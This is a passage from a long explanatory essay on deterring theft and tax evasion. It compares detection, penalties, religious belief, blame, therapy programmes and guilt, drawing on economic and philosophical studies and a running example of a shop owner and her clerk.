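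These figures do not measure a fixed minority of people without morals. Evading the church tax took no effort, while a student with a die had to enter a false number to cheat. A shorter and clearer letter made earlier evaders about 65% more likely to increase their payment, so part of what looked like indifference was inattention. Others may have thought the church had no real claim on them. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that fewer than 9% of members attended services. A student who lies to an experimenter for five francs may never steal from a shop, although Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in such experiments also tended to cheat elsewhere.

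A small minority is still a serious problem for an employer who can't tell who belongs to it. If 22% of people would take everything they safely could, a shop with four randomly chosen employees would have a 63% chance of employing at least one of them. The owner has good reason to make theft easier to detect, even if most of her staff would never steal.

### Making wrongdoing easier to detect

One way to raise the chance of being caught is to get the information from somebody other than the suspect. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority, so a worker who underreports his wages contradicts a record the authority already has. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost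 no evasion on income reported by a third party, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports.

An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* estimated that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties such as employers reported, and on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2%. That low rate doesn't show that most taxpayers are honest, because most of their income was hard to hide. Nor does the gap between the two rates prove that most would cheat if they could, since people with self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways.

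In their 2010 working paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues found that people reported substantially more income the year after being audited, apparently because they now thought an audit was more likely. Letters threatening an audit also increased reported income, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of one. In Bavaria, letters announcing audits increased payments among people who had previously evaded but had no significant effect on those who had already been paying in full.

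The Danish DNA register raises the chance of detection for a narrower group. The 42% fall in reconviction mentioned earlier comes from Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*. A reform in May 2005 let the police register anyone charged with an offense that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October the share of charged people added to the register had risen from 4% to almost 40%. Anker and colleagues compared people charged before the reform with similar people charged after it. Registration reduced the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, from about 15%. After three years the reduction was 4.7 points, from 37.5%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

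Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from better detection by using the laboratory's processing time, which is usually up to four weeks. If the police charged someone very soon after a crime, a match in the register could not have led them to that person, so a fall in these quick charges must come from deterrence. Anker and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by about 2.7%. Researchers usually find a much smaller response to police numbers, probably because hiring 1% more officers raises the chance of detection by less than 1%.

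### How offenders adapt

Some people respond to better detection by changing how they offend. One of the Bavarian letters said that the church would audit half of those who paid €10 or less and none of those who paid more. Payments then clustered just above €10, the least that someone who owed more could pay to avoid an audit.

In Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that their declared revenue was lower than other records suggested. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal (2017) found that the firms then declared more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also declared 96 cents of extra costs, which were harder to check. As a result, the authority collected very little additional tax.

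Burglars could likewise take care not to leave DNA. Anker and colleagues doubt that many do, because people shed skin cells constantly and many offenders don't even avoid leaving fingerprints. Matches between registered people and crime scenes also rose sharply after the reform. But a DNA register doesn't help the shop owner, because the clerk's work leaves his DNA on the till anyway. If she starts counting the cash every night, the clerk can let a friend leave without paying or sell something without entering the sale, so she would need to check the stock as well.

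### When the inspector also has a choice

Offenders react to the chance of detection, but the owner or state that sets it also reacts to them. An owner who believes her clerk is honest will stop spending her evenings counting cash. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that this undermines the usual case for heavier penalties. He accused other scholars of treating an opponent who makes plans as if he were part of nature, like the weather.

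Suppose that each night the clerk decides whether to steal $60 from the till, and the owner decides whether to check it without knowing his choice. Checking takes time worth $10 to her and always reveals a theft. If she catches him, he pays a $200 fine, and she gets her $60 back from that.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If she always checks, he never steals, so she wastes $10 a night. If she stops checking, he steals every night, so she has to start checking again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, each in a way that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

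The clerk is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain. If *p* is the chance that she checks, then

200*p* = 60, so *p* = 30%.

The owner is indifferent when the $10 cost of checking equals the loss she can expect if she doesn't check. If *s* is the chance that he steals, then

60*s* = 10, so *s* is about 17%.

The fine appears only in the first equation. If it doubles to $400, she needs to check only half as often to keep him indifferent, and he steals exactly as often as before.

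| Fine | Cost of a check | How often she checks | How often he steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10 | 30% | 17% |
| $400 | $10 | 15% | 17% |
| $1,200 | $10 | 5% | 17% |
| $200 | $5 | 30% | 8% |

The last row shows that cheaper checks do reduce theft in this game. The owner is then willing to check even if theft is rarer, so theft has to become rarer before she is indifferent between checking and not checking.

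The same reasoning applies to conscience. If stealing makes the clerk feel $15 worth of guilt, she can keep him indifferent between stealing and not stealing by checking on 22.5% of nights, and he still steals on 17% of nights. An appeal to his conscience would save her some time but prevent no thefts, unless it made him feel at least $60 worth of guilt, which would stop him completely.

Critics replied that the result depends on the details of the game. It does not hold for very small penalties. With a fine of less than $60, the clerk would steal every night even if he knew she would check, so raising the fine from $50 to $200 would prevent most thefts. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook (1990) objected that a single encounter between two players is a poor model of real enforcement, which involves many people who meet repeatedly.

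Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen (1992) pointed out that the order of moves matters. Suppose the owner can commit in advance to checking on slightly more than 30% of nights, perhaps by paying an outside bookkeeper to choose them at random. The clerk then never steals, and the owner spends about $3 a night on average, instead of losing $10 a night in the original game. A $400 fine would cut that to about $1.50. Heavier penalties therefore help an inspector who can keep such a commitment. But once the clerk is honest, every check looks like a waste of money, and the owner will be tempted to dismiss the bookkeeper.

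*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), by the sociologist Heiko Rauhut, tested Tsebelis's theory in a laboratory experiment in which some participants could steal money and others could pay to inspect them. Higher penalties led to fewer inspections, as Tsebelis had predicted, but also to less stealing, which he had not predicted. This is decent evidence against the claim that penalties make no difference to offending, at least when participants feel the penalty immediately, as convicted criminals usually do not. It also supports Tsebelis's argument that inspectors may do less when a government raises penalties.

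### Gods who watch

People who believe in an all-seeing god expect every wrong act to be detected, even when the camera is broken, so this belief would solve the owner's problem without inspections. The idea is at least as old as the Sisyphus fragment, a speech from a Greek play of the fifth century BC that ancient writers attributed to Critias or Euripides. The speaker says that laws stopped open violence but people kept doing wrong in secret, and that a clever man then invented gods who hear everything people say, see everything they do, and notice even silent plans to do evil.

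Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested a modern version of the idea in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*. They asked 591 people from eight communities, in places as far apart as Siberia, Tanzania, Fiji and Brazil, to divide 30 coins between two cups. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and then rolled a die with two colors. If one color came up, the coin went into the chosen cup. If the other came up, it went into the other cup. Players could easily cheat because nobody else knew which cup they had chosen. In one round of the game, one cup was for the player and the other was for a stranger of the same religion who lived far away. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each.

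People who said their god punishes more and knows more about what humans think and do gave more coins to a distant stranger. Martin Lang and colleagues (2019) found a broadly similar pattern among more than 2,000 people in 15 societies.

These studies compare people who already have different beliefs, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the honesty. Communities that teach children about a punishing god may also teach them to be fair in other ways. Experiments that directly prompt religious thoughts have had mixed results. Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported in 2007 that people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences that contained religious words, but a larger replication by Gomes and McCullough (2015) found no such effect. The coins in Purzycki's game also went to people of the player's own religion, so the results provide little evidence about how believers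 treat outsiders.

In another study by Shariff and Norenzayan (2011), students who believed in a more punishing god cheated less on a test than those who believed in a more forgiving one. For a clerk who expects God to see the theft and forgive it, *f* is close to zero. A clerk who believes in no god is in the same position as the speaker in the fragment, who thinks the watching gods are a useful invention and so has nothing to fear from them.

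## Can an agent's motives be changed when argument has failed?

A clerk who fears neither divine punishment nor being caught on camera would still not take money from the till if he had a moral aversion to stealing. Arguments may be unable to give him that aversion, but people have long tried to instill it by other means, such as training, blame and, more recently, therapy.

### Habit and conscience

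In *Transition from Ethics to Political Philosophy*, the last part of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle doubts that argument is enough to make most people good. He thinks it can encourage young people who already love what is noble. But most people, he says, avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and they know nothing of nobler pleasures because they have never tasted any. A man who lives by his emotions "will not hear an argument that dissuades him, nor understand it if he does."

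Aristotle says habit has to prepare a student's soul, just as earth has to be prepared before seed will grow in it. Self-restraint is unpleasant at first, especially for the young, but stops being painful once they are used to it. He therefore wants laws to regulate upbringing, and adult life too, since adults have to keep practicing. He thinks people hate an individual who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but don't find the law burdensome in the same way. He also reports the view that legislators should appeal to what is noble when they address people with good habits, punish those who disobey, and banish the incurable.

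This is discouraging for an owner whose clerk is already 25. Aristotle says it is hard, if not impossible, for argument to remove long-standing character traits, but he does not rule out other ways of removing them.

Mill thought that people acquire a conscience, much as they learn to speak or to farm. Sympathy, fear, childhood memories and the wish for other people's esteem become attached to the idea of duty, partly through external sanctions. A boy whose parents punish him for stealing may therefore develop an internal sanction that no longer depends on his parents finding out.

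But Mill also thought that a moral feeling based only on training could dissolve when an educated person examined it. If the clerk realized that theft bothers him only because his father used to hit him for it, it might stop bothering him. Mill expected concern for others to survive such an examination because it builds on a natural desire for unity with other people. Living among equals strengthens this desire, since equals can cooperate only if they consider one another's interests. (He makes an exception for masters and slaves, and notes that an absolute monarch has no equals.) He adds that even a man with none of this feeling has a selfish interest in other people having it.

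### Blame that creates the concern it appeals to

On Williams's theory of reasons, the owner often can't truthfully tell the clerk that he had a reason to leave the money alone, but she will probably blame him as though he had one. Williams noticed that people do this all the time. In an example that the legal philosopher John Gardner quotes, we blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to be concerned about her.

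Williams's later essay *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995) suggests how such blame could still work. Blame can be "proleptic", meaning it treats something as already true and may help make it true. Most people want the respect of those they respect. If the clerk respects the owner and learns that she thinks badly of him for the theft, he now has a reason not to steal again, although he may have had none on Friday.

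In *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, Tsai (2017) compares blame to parents lending a teenager their car and saying they trust him, though they don't quite, in the hope that he will become trustworthy. How blame works depends on what the person blamed already cares about. A clerk who values honesty needs only a reminder. One who values it a little may come to give it more weight. One who doesn't value it at all, but wants his employer's or coworkers' good opinion, may begin to value honesty to keep that good opinion. Blame cannot change his motives if he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him either.

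Tsai accepts that caring about honesty for the sake of someone's good opinion is second best. He hopes this motive will develop, just as a child who shares toys to avoid a time-out may later share them because it is fair. Until then, the clerk is responding to an external sanction, so the new motive still depends on the owner finding out. Tsai offers no evidence on how often adults get past this stage. He also points out that people tend to resent blame they think is unjustified and to do the opposite of what the blamer wants, so a clerk who thinks the owner exploits her staff may only become more hostile.

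In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) objects that blame of the kind Williams described is basically similar to intimidation. In the film *The Big Lebowski*, Walter Sobchak smashes a car to teach a teenager not to steal from him and his friend. That gives the boy a reason not to provoke Walter, just as a student who longs for the star quarterback's approval has a reason to do what the quarterback likes. Neither the boy nor the student has to think the demands are justified.

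Bagley prefers the anger of Margaret in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Her husband Henry, who once kept a mistress, refuses to let her sister stay the night because the sister has had a lover. Margaret wants him to see that this is unfair and inhumane. An apology he made only to keep the peace at home would be worthless to her.

This kind of anger is puzzling, though. If Henry would come to agree by thinking clearly, Margaret could calmly point out what he has missed. If he wouldn't, her anger seems pointless. Bagley's solution is that there may be no fact about what Henry would conclude, because a person's existing motives can support several different conclusions, all reachable by sound reasoning. Angry blame is a demand that he reach a particular one. Miranda Fricker, in *What's the Point of Blame* (2016), likewise thinks that the purpose of such blame is to bring the wrongdoer's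 moral understanding closer to the blamer's. A clerk who seems not to care may be undecided in Bagley's sense, and then the owner has a reason to be angry with him. Her anger may still fail to change him, as Margaret's does when Henry accuses her of blackmail and she decides to leave him.

### Fyfe's theory that morality is for shaping desires

Williams treated blame's power to create motives as one feature of moral life, but in Alonzo Fyfe's desirism, changing people's motives is the main purpose of moral practice. Fyfe argues in *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012) that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. If your having a certain desire would help me get something I want, I have a reason to give you that desire. Nearly everybody would be better off if others were averse to lying, killing and stealing, so nearly everybody has reason to use praise and punishment to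 spread such aversions.

On this theory, condemning the clerk may be worthwhile even if he rejects everything the owner says, because condemnation is meant to change his desires rather than his beliefs. It may also influence other employees who hear about it. If it gives the clerk an aversion to stealing, the owner has raised *g*, which restrains him even when *p* is zero.

The Desirism Wiki lists four conditions for using praise and punishment to change an agent's motives. Experience must be able to change some desires, praise and punishment must be among the experiences that do so, the people who use them must be able to predict the results at least roughly, and somebody must be in a position to use them.

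Fyfe (2018) accepts that people are not to blame where blame can have no effect. Condemnation can do little to weaken people's aversion to severe pain, for example, so we don't blame someone who acts on it. The same reasoning seems to excuse a clerk whose desires nobody can change, even though he is the one the owner most wants to condemn. A desirist could answer that condemning him still strengthens everyone else's aversion to theft.

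That answer leads to a worse difficulty, which Fyfe himself raised. If punishment shapes the desires of everyone who hears of it, a court could get the same benefit by knowingly convicting an innocent man whom the public believed guilty, and perhaps by punishing a thief's children too. Fyfe deferred the problem. He could say that people also have strong reasons to promote an aversion to punishing the innocent, and that judges with this aversion would refuse. This seems right, but it protects innocent people only as long as everyone else's reasons, on balance, happen to favor them.

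Two readers of the 2012 post doubted that desires are so easy to manage. One said that wanting not to be robbed doesn't obviously give you a reason to promote the same desire in others, because "psychology is not that straightforward." The other asked for social science data instead of philosophy. He had a point, because whether anyone can reliably change what an adult wants is an empirical question.

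### Therapy for criminals in Liberia

In *Reducing Crime and Violence*, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) tested cognitive behavioral therapy on 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia, who were already involved in crime and violence. Their average age was 25. This kind of therapy teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts and practice better reactions. The researchers assigned therapy by public draw and $200 in cash by a second draw, so some men got both and some got neither.

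Therapy lasted eight weeks. Groups of 20 men met three times a week for three or four hours. The group leaders, most of whom were former fighters or criminals, also visited the men on other days. They taught the men to control their anger, to plan ahead, and to see themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts. The men practiced these skills in role-plays and then in real situations.

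About ten years later, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues interviewed 833 of the men for *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023). They combined seven measures, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon, into an index of antisocial behavior. The table shows how each group differed from the men who got neither therapy nor cash. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the men differed from one another. A negative number means less antisocial behavior.

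| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy, then cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

These changes in the overall index are modest, but thefts and robberies fell a lot. After ten years, men who had received neither therapy nor cash reported about 1.8 of these crimes every two weeks, and men who had received therapy reported about half as many. Of 30 scholars who made predictions beforehand, almost all had expected therapy alone to have no effect by then. The result for therapy alone is statistically borderline, and the effect oddly nearly vanished after one year and then came back. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the one-year estimate may have been noisy.

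Most of the businesses that the men started with the cash failed within a year, so higher incomes probably don't explain why therapy and cash together had a steadier effect. The researchers suspect that the money let the men keep practicing their new identity for a few more months, because they could afford food, a room and decent clothes.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the quarter of the men who had been most violent and criminal at the start. This is encouraging because they had kept offending despite very severe threats. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died. About a quarter of these deaths were violent, mostly killings by mobs who suspected the men of theft.

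But it isn't clear that therapy changed what the men valued. Blattman and colleagues also measured attitudes to crime, helpful behavior, and whether the men dressed like ordinary members of society. They found no significant change in these measures as a group for men who had therapy, with or without cash. Men who had both therapy and cash did become more patient, according to questions and games played for real money. But a separate analysis of the one-year data, *Combining cash transfers and cognitive behavioral therapy to reduce antisocial behavior*, found no evidence that patience, self-control or related mental skills explained the fall in crime.

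If greater patience turns out to be the reason, therapy may have made some of these men easier to deter without making them more honest. A clerk who learns to think about Saturday will give more weight to the owner's threat to count the till. But he would have no new reason not to steal on a night when he was sure nobody could trace the theft to him.

### Slowing down in Chicago

Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, studied a program for boys in poor parts of Chicago called Becoming a Man. In its first exercise, one boy holds a ball and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Nearly all of them use force. The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boy who was holding it usually says he would have handed it over if asked.

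In the first trial, with 2,740 students, the program offered one-hour group sessions once a week for a school year. In the second, with 2,064 students, it offered more sessions over two years. While the programs lasted, taking part reduced total arrests by 28% to 35% and arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. The effect on arrests did not last after the first program ended, though more of its participants graduated from high school. A third trial, in a juvenile detention center, tested a wider set of reforms that included a similar course. The reforms reduced the share of boys who returned to the center within 18 months by 21%.

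The group leaders mostly avoided telling the boys what was right or wrong. They accepted that a boy in a dangerous neighborhood may sometimes need to fight so that others don't see him as an easy victim. But reacting the same way to a teacher who tells him to be quiet causes trouble. Heller and colleagues think the program worked by getting boys to stop and ask what sort of situation they were in. In one test, they led boys to believe that a classmate had provoked them, then gave them a chance to retaliate. Boys from the program took 80% longer to decide, but they retaliated about as much as boys who had not taken part. Surveys gave no positive evidence that self-control, perseverance or social skills had improved, although fewer than half of the students in the first trial answered them.

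So the program seems to have changed behavior without making the boys kinder. A staff member at the detention center told the researchers that about 20% of the boys would harm people if they were free, while the other 80% would never have been locked up if they could have had ten minutes of their lives back. Slowing down should help the 80%, but it is unlikely to stop a clerk who has had all week to think and has calmly decided to take the $800.

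### Attitudes in Sudan, and two programs for psychopaths

The most direct attempt to change a value was an experiment in Sudan, where many families have their daughters' genitals cut. Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2016) made several versions of a feature film about an extended family. In some, relatives argued about whether to cut a girl, while a control version left the subject out. The films that included the argument improved viewers' attitudes toward uncut girls, and one of them had a relatively lasting effect. The researchers measured attitudes with a timed sorting test, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but they did not find out whether parents who saw the films went on to have fewer daughters cut.

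The films also presented the dispute as one between relatives, so viewers heard both sides from people like themselves rather than from outsiders telling them their customs were wrong. This approach is closer to persuasion than conditioning, and it presumably depended on viewers already caring about their daughters.

Psychopaths are a harder test, and one well-known attempt to treat them may have made them worse. In the 1960s and 1970s, a maximum-security hospital in Ontario ran an intensive therapeutic community, where patients spent most of their waking hours in group therapy that they largely led themselves. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared former patients with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison, and followed them for an average of ten and a half years. Among men who were not psychopaths, 22% of the treated group committed another violent offense,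 compared with 39% of the untreated group. Among psychopaths, more than three-quarters of the treated group did so, compared with 55% of the untreated group.

The researchers speculated that psychopaths had learned to read other people's feelings and used this skill to exploit them. If so, the therapy improved their understanding of others without making them care about others. However, the men were not randomly assigned, and the program was so extreme, sometimes involving nudity and LSD, that its results are weak evidence about ordinary therapy.

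Results have been much better at the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which treats violent boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons can't manage. Staff there rate each boy's behavior every day, and good ratings soon earn him privileges. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied 141 boys with marked psychopathic traits. Those given the usual treatment in juvenile institutions were more than twice as likely as the Mendota boys to commit a violent offense in the two years after release. Assignment was again not random, so the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the groups. The finding is still striking, because Lardén, Högström and Långström (2021), in *Effectiveness of an Individual Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention for Serious, Young Male Violent Offenders*, describe the usual results of psychological treatment for such offenders in residential care as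 unsatisfactory. The Mendota result suggests that psychopathic traits don't make a young person untreatable, though a boy can learn that good behavior earns privileges without coming to dislike violence.

### Telling real change from pretended change

A clerk who wants his keys back has an incentive to claim that he has changed. The Ontario hospital had this problem with psychopaths, who behaved worse during the program than other patients but were just as likely to reach positions of trust and to receive early recommendations for release.

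In Liberia the researchers relied on what the men said about their own crimes, so they checked some of the answers. After the one-year survey, local researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men, then judged whether each had recently stolen, gambled, used marijuana or been homeless, without knowing his survey answers. Their judgments matched the survey about 80% of the time, and men who had received therapy were no more likely than the others to have hidden something. Blattman and colleagues add that therapy had little effect on some of what the group leaders had emphasized most, such as anticriminal values. Men who were just repeating their lessons would have claimed improvement there too. Nobody repeated these checks after ten years, but a man would need unusual persistence to keep up a pretense that long with no reward.

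These checks can show that someone really steals less, but not why. To find out why, the owner would have to change the expected sanction and see whether the clerk steals. She could, for example, leave the camera visibly unplugged and secretly count the till. If fear is all that restrains the clerk, he will start stealing once he believes that *p* has fallen to zero, whereas a clerk with a moral aversion to stealing will not.

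The test is informative only if the clerk doesn't suspect it, and he probably will if he has just asked for his keys back. It also shows only whether he would steal the amount at stake. Someone like Hume's sensible knave would leave $60 alone for years while he waited for a chance at $8,000. Each night the clerk takes nothing makes it somewhat more likely that he has changed, but this evidence is weaker the more he stands to gain later from being trusted.

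### Objections to threatening people and to remaking them

Some philosophers think that both threats and conditioning wrong the person subjected to them, even when they work. G. W. F. Hegel complained that justifying punishment as a threat is like raising a stick to a dog, because it treats a man as something to frighten rather than as a free being who deserves respect. Aristotle had reported, without objecting, the view that a bad man who desires only pleasure needs pain to correct him, "like a beast of burden."

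Conditioning interferes with the clerk's values, which threats at least leave alone, and if it succeeds he may never have judged for himself whether the change was good. P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* describes an "objective attitude" toward people, in which we see them as things to manage, cure or train. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see only this way, but we can't really quarrel or reason with him. Strawson thought that we sometimes have good grounds for this attitude, for instance toward someone who is seriously deranged, but that we could not take it toward everyone all the time and still have ordinary human relationships. He did not deny that blame and punishment regulate behavior but, as Tsai notes, he thought this was "not even the right sort of basis" for them.

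Tsai argues that blame gets closer to manipulation and coercion the less its target shares the blamer's values. A clerk who already cares about honesty only has to recognize that the owner is right, but if he doesn't care about it, blame has to work by making him fear losing her respect. Tsai thinks that threatening to withdraw respect can hurt more than an ordinary threat, because our sense of our own worth depends partly on what others think of us. He also replies to this worry by pointing out that people are hardly ever moved by reasons alone, even in honest discussion, and that someone who blames another person, sometimes to her own disadvantage, may be showing that she takes him seriously.

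Strawson's worry applies much more to some of these trials than to others. The men in Liberia and the students in Chicago chose whether to attend sessions in which they were asked to examine their own reactions. That engages a person's judgment more than it bypasses it. The Ontario patients had no such choice and had to satisfy the staff before they could leave.

Jean Hampton and Antony Duff answered Hegel's complaint by arguing that punishment can be a way of communicating with the offender. In *The Moral Education Theory of Punishment* (1984), Hampton compares punishment to an electric fence. She argues that a cow learns only that touching the fence hurts, but a person can also ask why the fence is there, and the state should answer that the act on the other side is wrong. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and later work, Duff describes punishment as a kind of secular penance that should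 press the offender to face what he has done, repent, and reconcile with those he has wronged, while leaving him free to refuse.

Critics ask why condemning a theft requires a fine or prison, since a judge could condemn it in words. Duff answers that words are easy to ignore. A lasting burden keeps the offender's attention on the wrong, and accepting it lets him apologize by bearing a hardship. This answer is persuasive for someone who half knows that he has done wrong, like the clerk who stole because he was in debt. The clerk who doesn't care will understand the condemnation but mind only the fine. Hampton and Duff could still say that the court treated him better than a dog, because it gave him a reason he was free to accept or reject.

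Duff requires that the offender stay free to refuse, which also limits what a court may do to change him. If the court kept the clerk locked up until he repented, it would be managing him in the way Strawson described, and it would give him a strong reason to fake repentance.

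## Which stops more harm, an appeal to conscience or a threat?

The owner can't count on blame or therapy to change her clerk by Friday. She has a few spare hours a week, which she could spend either counting the till or appealing to whatever conscience her staff already have. Governments face the same choice. Shavell's 2002 article compares the two methods in theory, and several tax authorities have tested both by sending moral appeals to some people and warnings to others.

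### Shavell's comparison of law and morality

Shavell asks what law and morality each cost society and how well each controls behavior. He counts rewards as part of morality too, since good acts may bring praise and a feeling of virtue. His comparison comes out roughly like this:

| | Law | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing a rule | Fairly cheap, because a legislature or court only has to write it | Expensive, because parents and teachers must instill it over years |
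| Precision | Can be very detailed | Must be simple enough for children to learn |
| Changing the rule | Fairly quick | Slow |
| Size of the sanction | Up to everything a person owns, plus prison | Limited by how much guilt he can feel and how much he minds disapproval |
| Chance that it applies | Depends on somebody catching him and proving the case | Certain for guilt, uncertain for disapproval |
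| Information needed | Outsiders must find out what he did, and may get it wrong | For guilt, none, because he knows what he did |
| Cost of enforcement | Police, courts and prisons | Nothing for guilt, little for disapproval |
| Incapacitation | Possible | Impossible |

Guilt is certain but limited, while legal penalties can be very large but are uncertain. Suppose a clerk's guilt over a theft would feel as bad as losing $15, and he would owe a $1,000 fine if the owner caught him. The fine deters him more than the guilt only if he thinks the chance of paying it is above 1.5%. On a Friday when the camera is broken, even this mild conscience deters him more than the law does. But it does almost nothing to keep him from stealing the full $800. Even with his guilt, he would need to think he had a 78.5% chance of paying the fine before it stopped him, or the fine would have to be much larger.

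If everyone had a strong enough conscience, the law would be a waste of money. Shavell thinks that even a few people without one can make it worth paying for. Suppose that 95 of a company's 100 employees would feel too guilty to steal and the other five would feel no guilt. A system of checks would cost $1,000, and it would have to cover all 100 employees because nobody knows which five need it. If those five would each take $20 worth of stationery, the company loses $100 and is better off ignoring the theft. If each would take $800, it loses $4,000, and the checks are worth buying.

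The case for relying on law is also stronger for firms. A firm has no conscience of its own, so morality can restrain it only through the people who work there, and it tends to restrain them less than if each acted alone. Someone who would feel too guilty to pour a can of oil into a stream may still go along with his company's decision to empty a tank into it. Many people contribute to such decisions, so an engineer, an accountant and a manager may each feel responsible for only a small part of the harm. The profit from a harmful decision can also be far larger than anything one person could gain by cheating a neighbor.

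Shavell uses these considerations to decide which acts should be controlled by law, by morality or by both. He leaves acts such as jumping a queue or breaking a lunch date to morality alone, because people gain little from them and they do little harm. Policing them would cost more than it saved, and a court would struggle to establish what had happened. Law and morality should both apply where the gain and the harm are often large, as with theft, fraud and assault. Law alone suits rules that are too technical to teach as morals, such as how thick the wall of a fuel tank must be. Few people would feel guilty about a tank wall that was slightly too thin, and teaching them to feel guilty would not be worth years of their childhood.

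Shavell tentatively suggests that societies already divide the work roughly this way. That is plausible, but nobody has measured most of the costs in the table, so it is easy to find a rough fit between theory and practice.

### The best use of guilt and virtue

Parents and schools have some choice about what they teach children to feel guilty about. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, asked how a society would use guilt and virtue if it wanted to make people as well off as possible overall. In their model, an act gives the person a benefit *b* (they call it *u*) and does harm *h* to others. Society would like him to act only when *b* is larger than *h*. It can teach him to feel guilt *g* if he acts and virtue *v* if he doesn't, so he holds back when

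*b* < *g* + *v*.

Teaching either feeling is costly, and people have a limited capacity for both. Nobody can feel extremely guilty all the time.

People feel guilt only when it fails to stop them, whereas they feel virtuous every time virtue works. Guilt is therefore better suited to acts it would stop most people from committing, and virtue to good behavior that is unusual. Suppose that guilt over a certain act is as bad as losing $50. If it stops 90 people out of 100, the other ten suffer $500 worth of guilt between them, which may be worth it to prevent 90 harms. If it stops only ten, the other 90 suffer $4,500 worth and still do harm. A good feeling worth $50 is easy to supply to ten unusual people, but supplying it to 90 for something ordinary would use up their limited capacity for feeling virtuous.

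Kaplow and Shavell (2007) concluded that guilt is best used where it can deter most harmful acts, and feelings of virtue where only a few people can be brought to behave well. This fits familiar reactions. We feel guilty if we shove somebody out of the way, but don't congratulate ourselves for walking round him. We admire a man who risks his life to rescue a stranger, but don't expect everyone else to feel ashamed.

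Society can't attach a separate amount of guilt to every possible act, though. Children learn that lying is wrong, and the feeling then covers lies of very different kinds. Suppose that any lie costs the liar $30 worth of guilt, and that virtue plays no part:

| Gain to the liar | Harm to others | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | He doesn't lie, and the guilt has prevented harm at no cost |
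| $60 | $80 | He lies and feels guilty, because the guilt was too weak |
| $20 | $5 | He doesn't lie, although the lie would have done more good than harm |
| $40 | $5 | He lies and feels guilty about a lie that did more good than harm |

Raising the guilt to $70 would stop the second lie, but also the last one. A law can make exceptions for such cases, but a feeling learned at age four usually can't.

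By this reasoning, guilt is a good way to prevent theft from a till, since most people can learn to feel enough of it to hold back. The teaching was wasted on the clerk who doesn't care. The model gives no way of reaching him, and making everyone else feel guiltier would not help. Kaplow and Shavell call their article preliminary and speculative because their assumptions about the cost and limits of moral teaching aren't based on firm knowledge of how moral feelings develop.

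The model also leaves out the law. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel include it in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (2025; draft published in 2026). They accept that guilt can partly replace policing, so a society whose members feel a lot of it needs less enforcement. But guilt is unpleasant, and people who break a rule anyway still suffer it. If many people feel guilty about breaking a rule, abolishing the rule is one way to make them better off.

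Ayres and colleagues use the example of New York City buses, where almost half of riders don't pay the fare. The usual remedies are bigger fines or more inspectors, but they point out that making the buses free would end both the evasion and the guilt. Texting while driving is different because people think it is wrong whether or not a law forbids it. A ban that stops some drivers from texting prevents crashes and spares those drivers the guilt.

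The two examples depend on what people feel guilty about. Ayres and colleagues read Shavell as assuming that people feel guilty about breaking moral norms, regardless of the law. In a 2010 model by Murat Mungan, people feel guilty only about crimes, and punishment relieves some of that guilt. Shame, unlike guilt, depends on other people knowing about the act. Guilt may lead a thief to confess, while fear of shame may make him hide the theft more carefully.

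The bus example seems a weak argument about guilt. If half the riders don't pay, most of the non-payers presumably feel little guilt, so abolishing the fare would relieve little guilt and lose a lot of revenue, though there may be other good reasons for free buses. *Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent*, a 2026 response to the essay, argues that guilt varies between people and over time. At the extreme, an amoralist feels no guilt about breaking a rule, so his feelings give lawmakers no reason to repeal it and give him no reason to obey it.

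### Letters to taxpayers in Minnesota

In 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue tested warnings and moral appeals on randomly chosen taxpayers. It sent three main kinds of letter in late January and early February, before the April filing deadline. Coleman (1996) reported the results for the department in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*.

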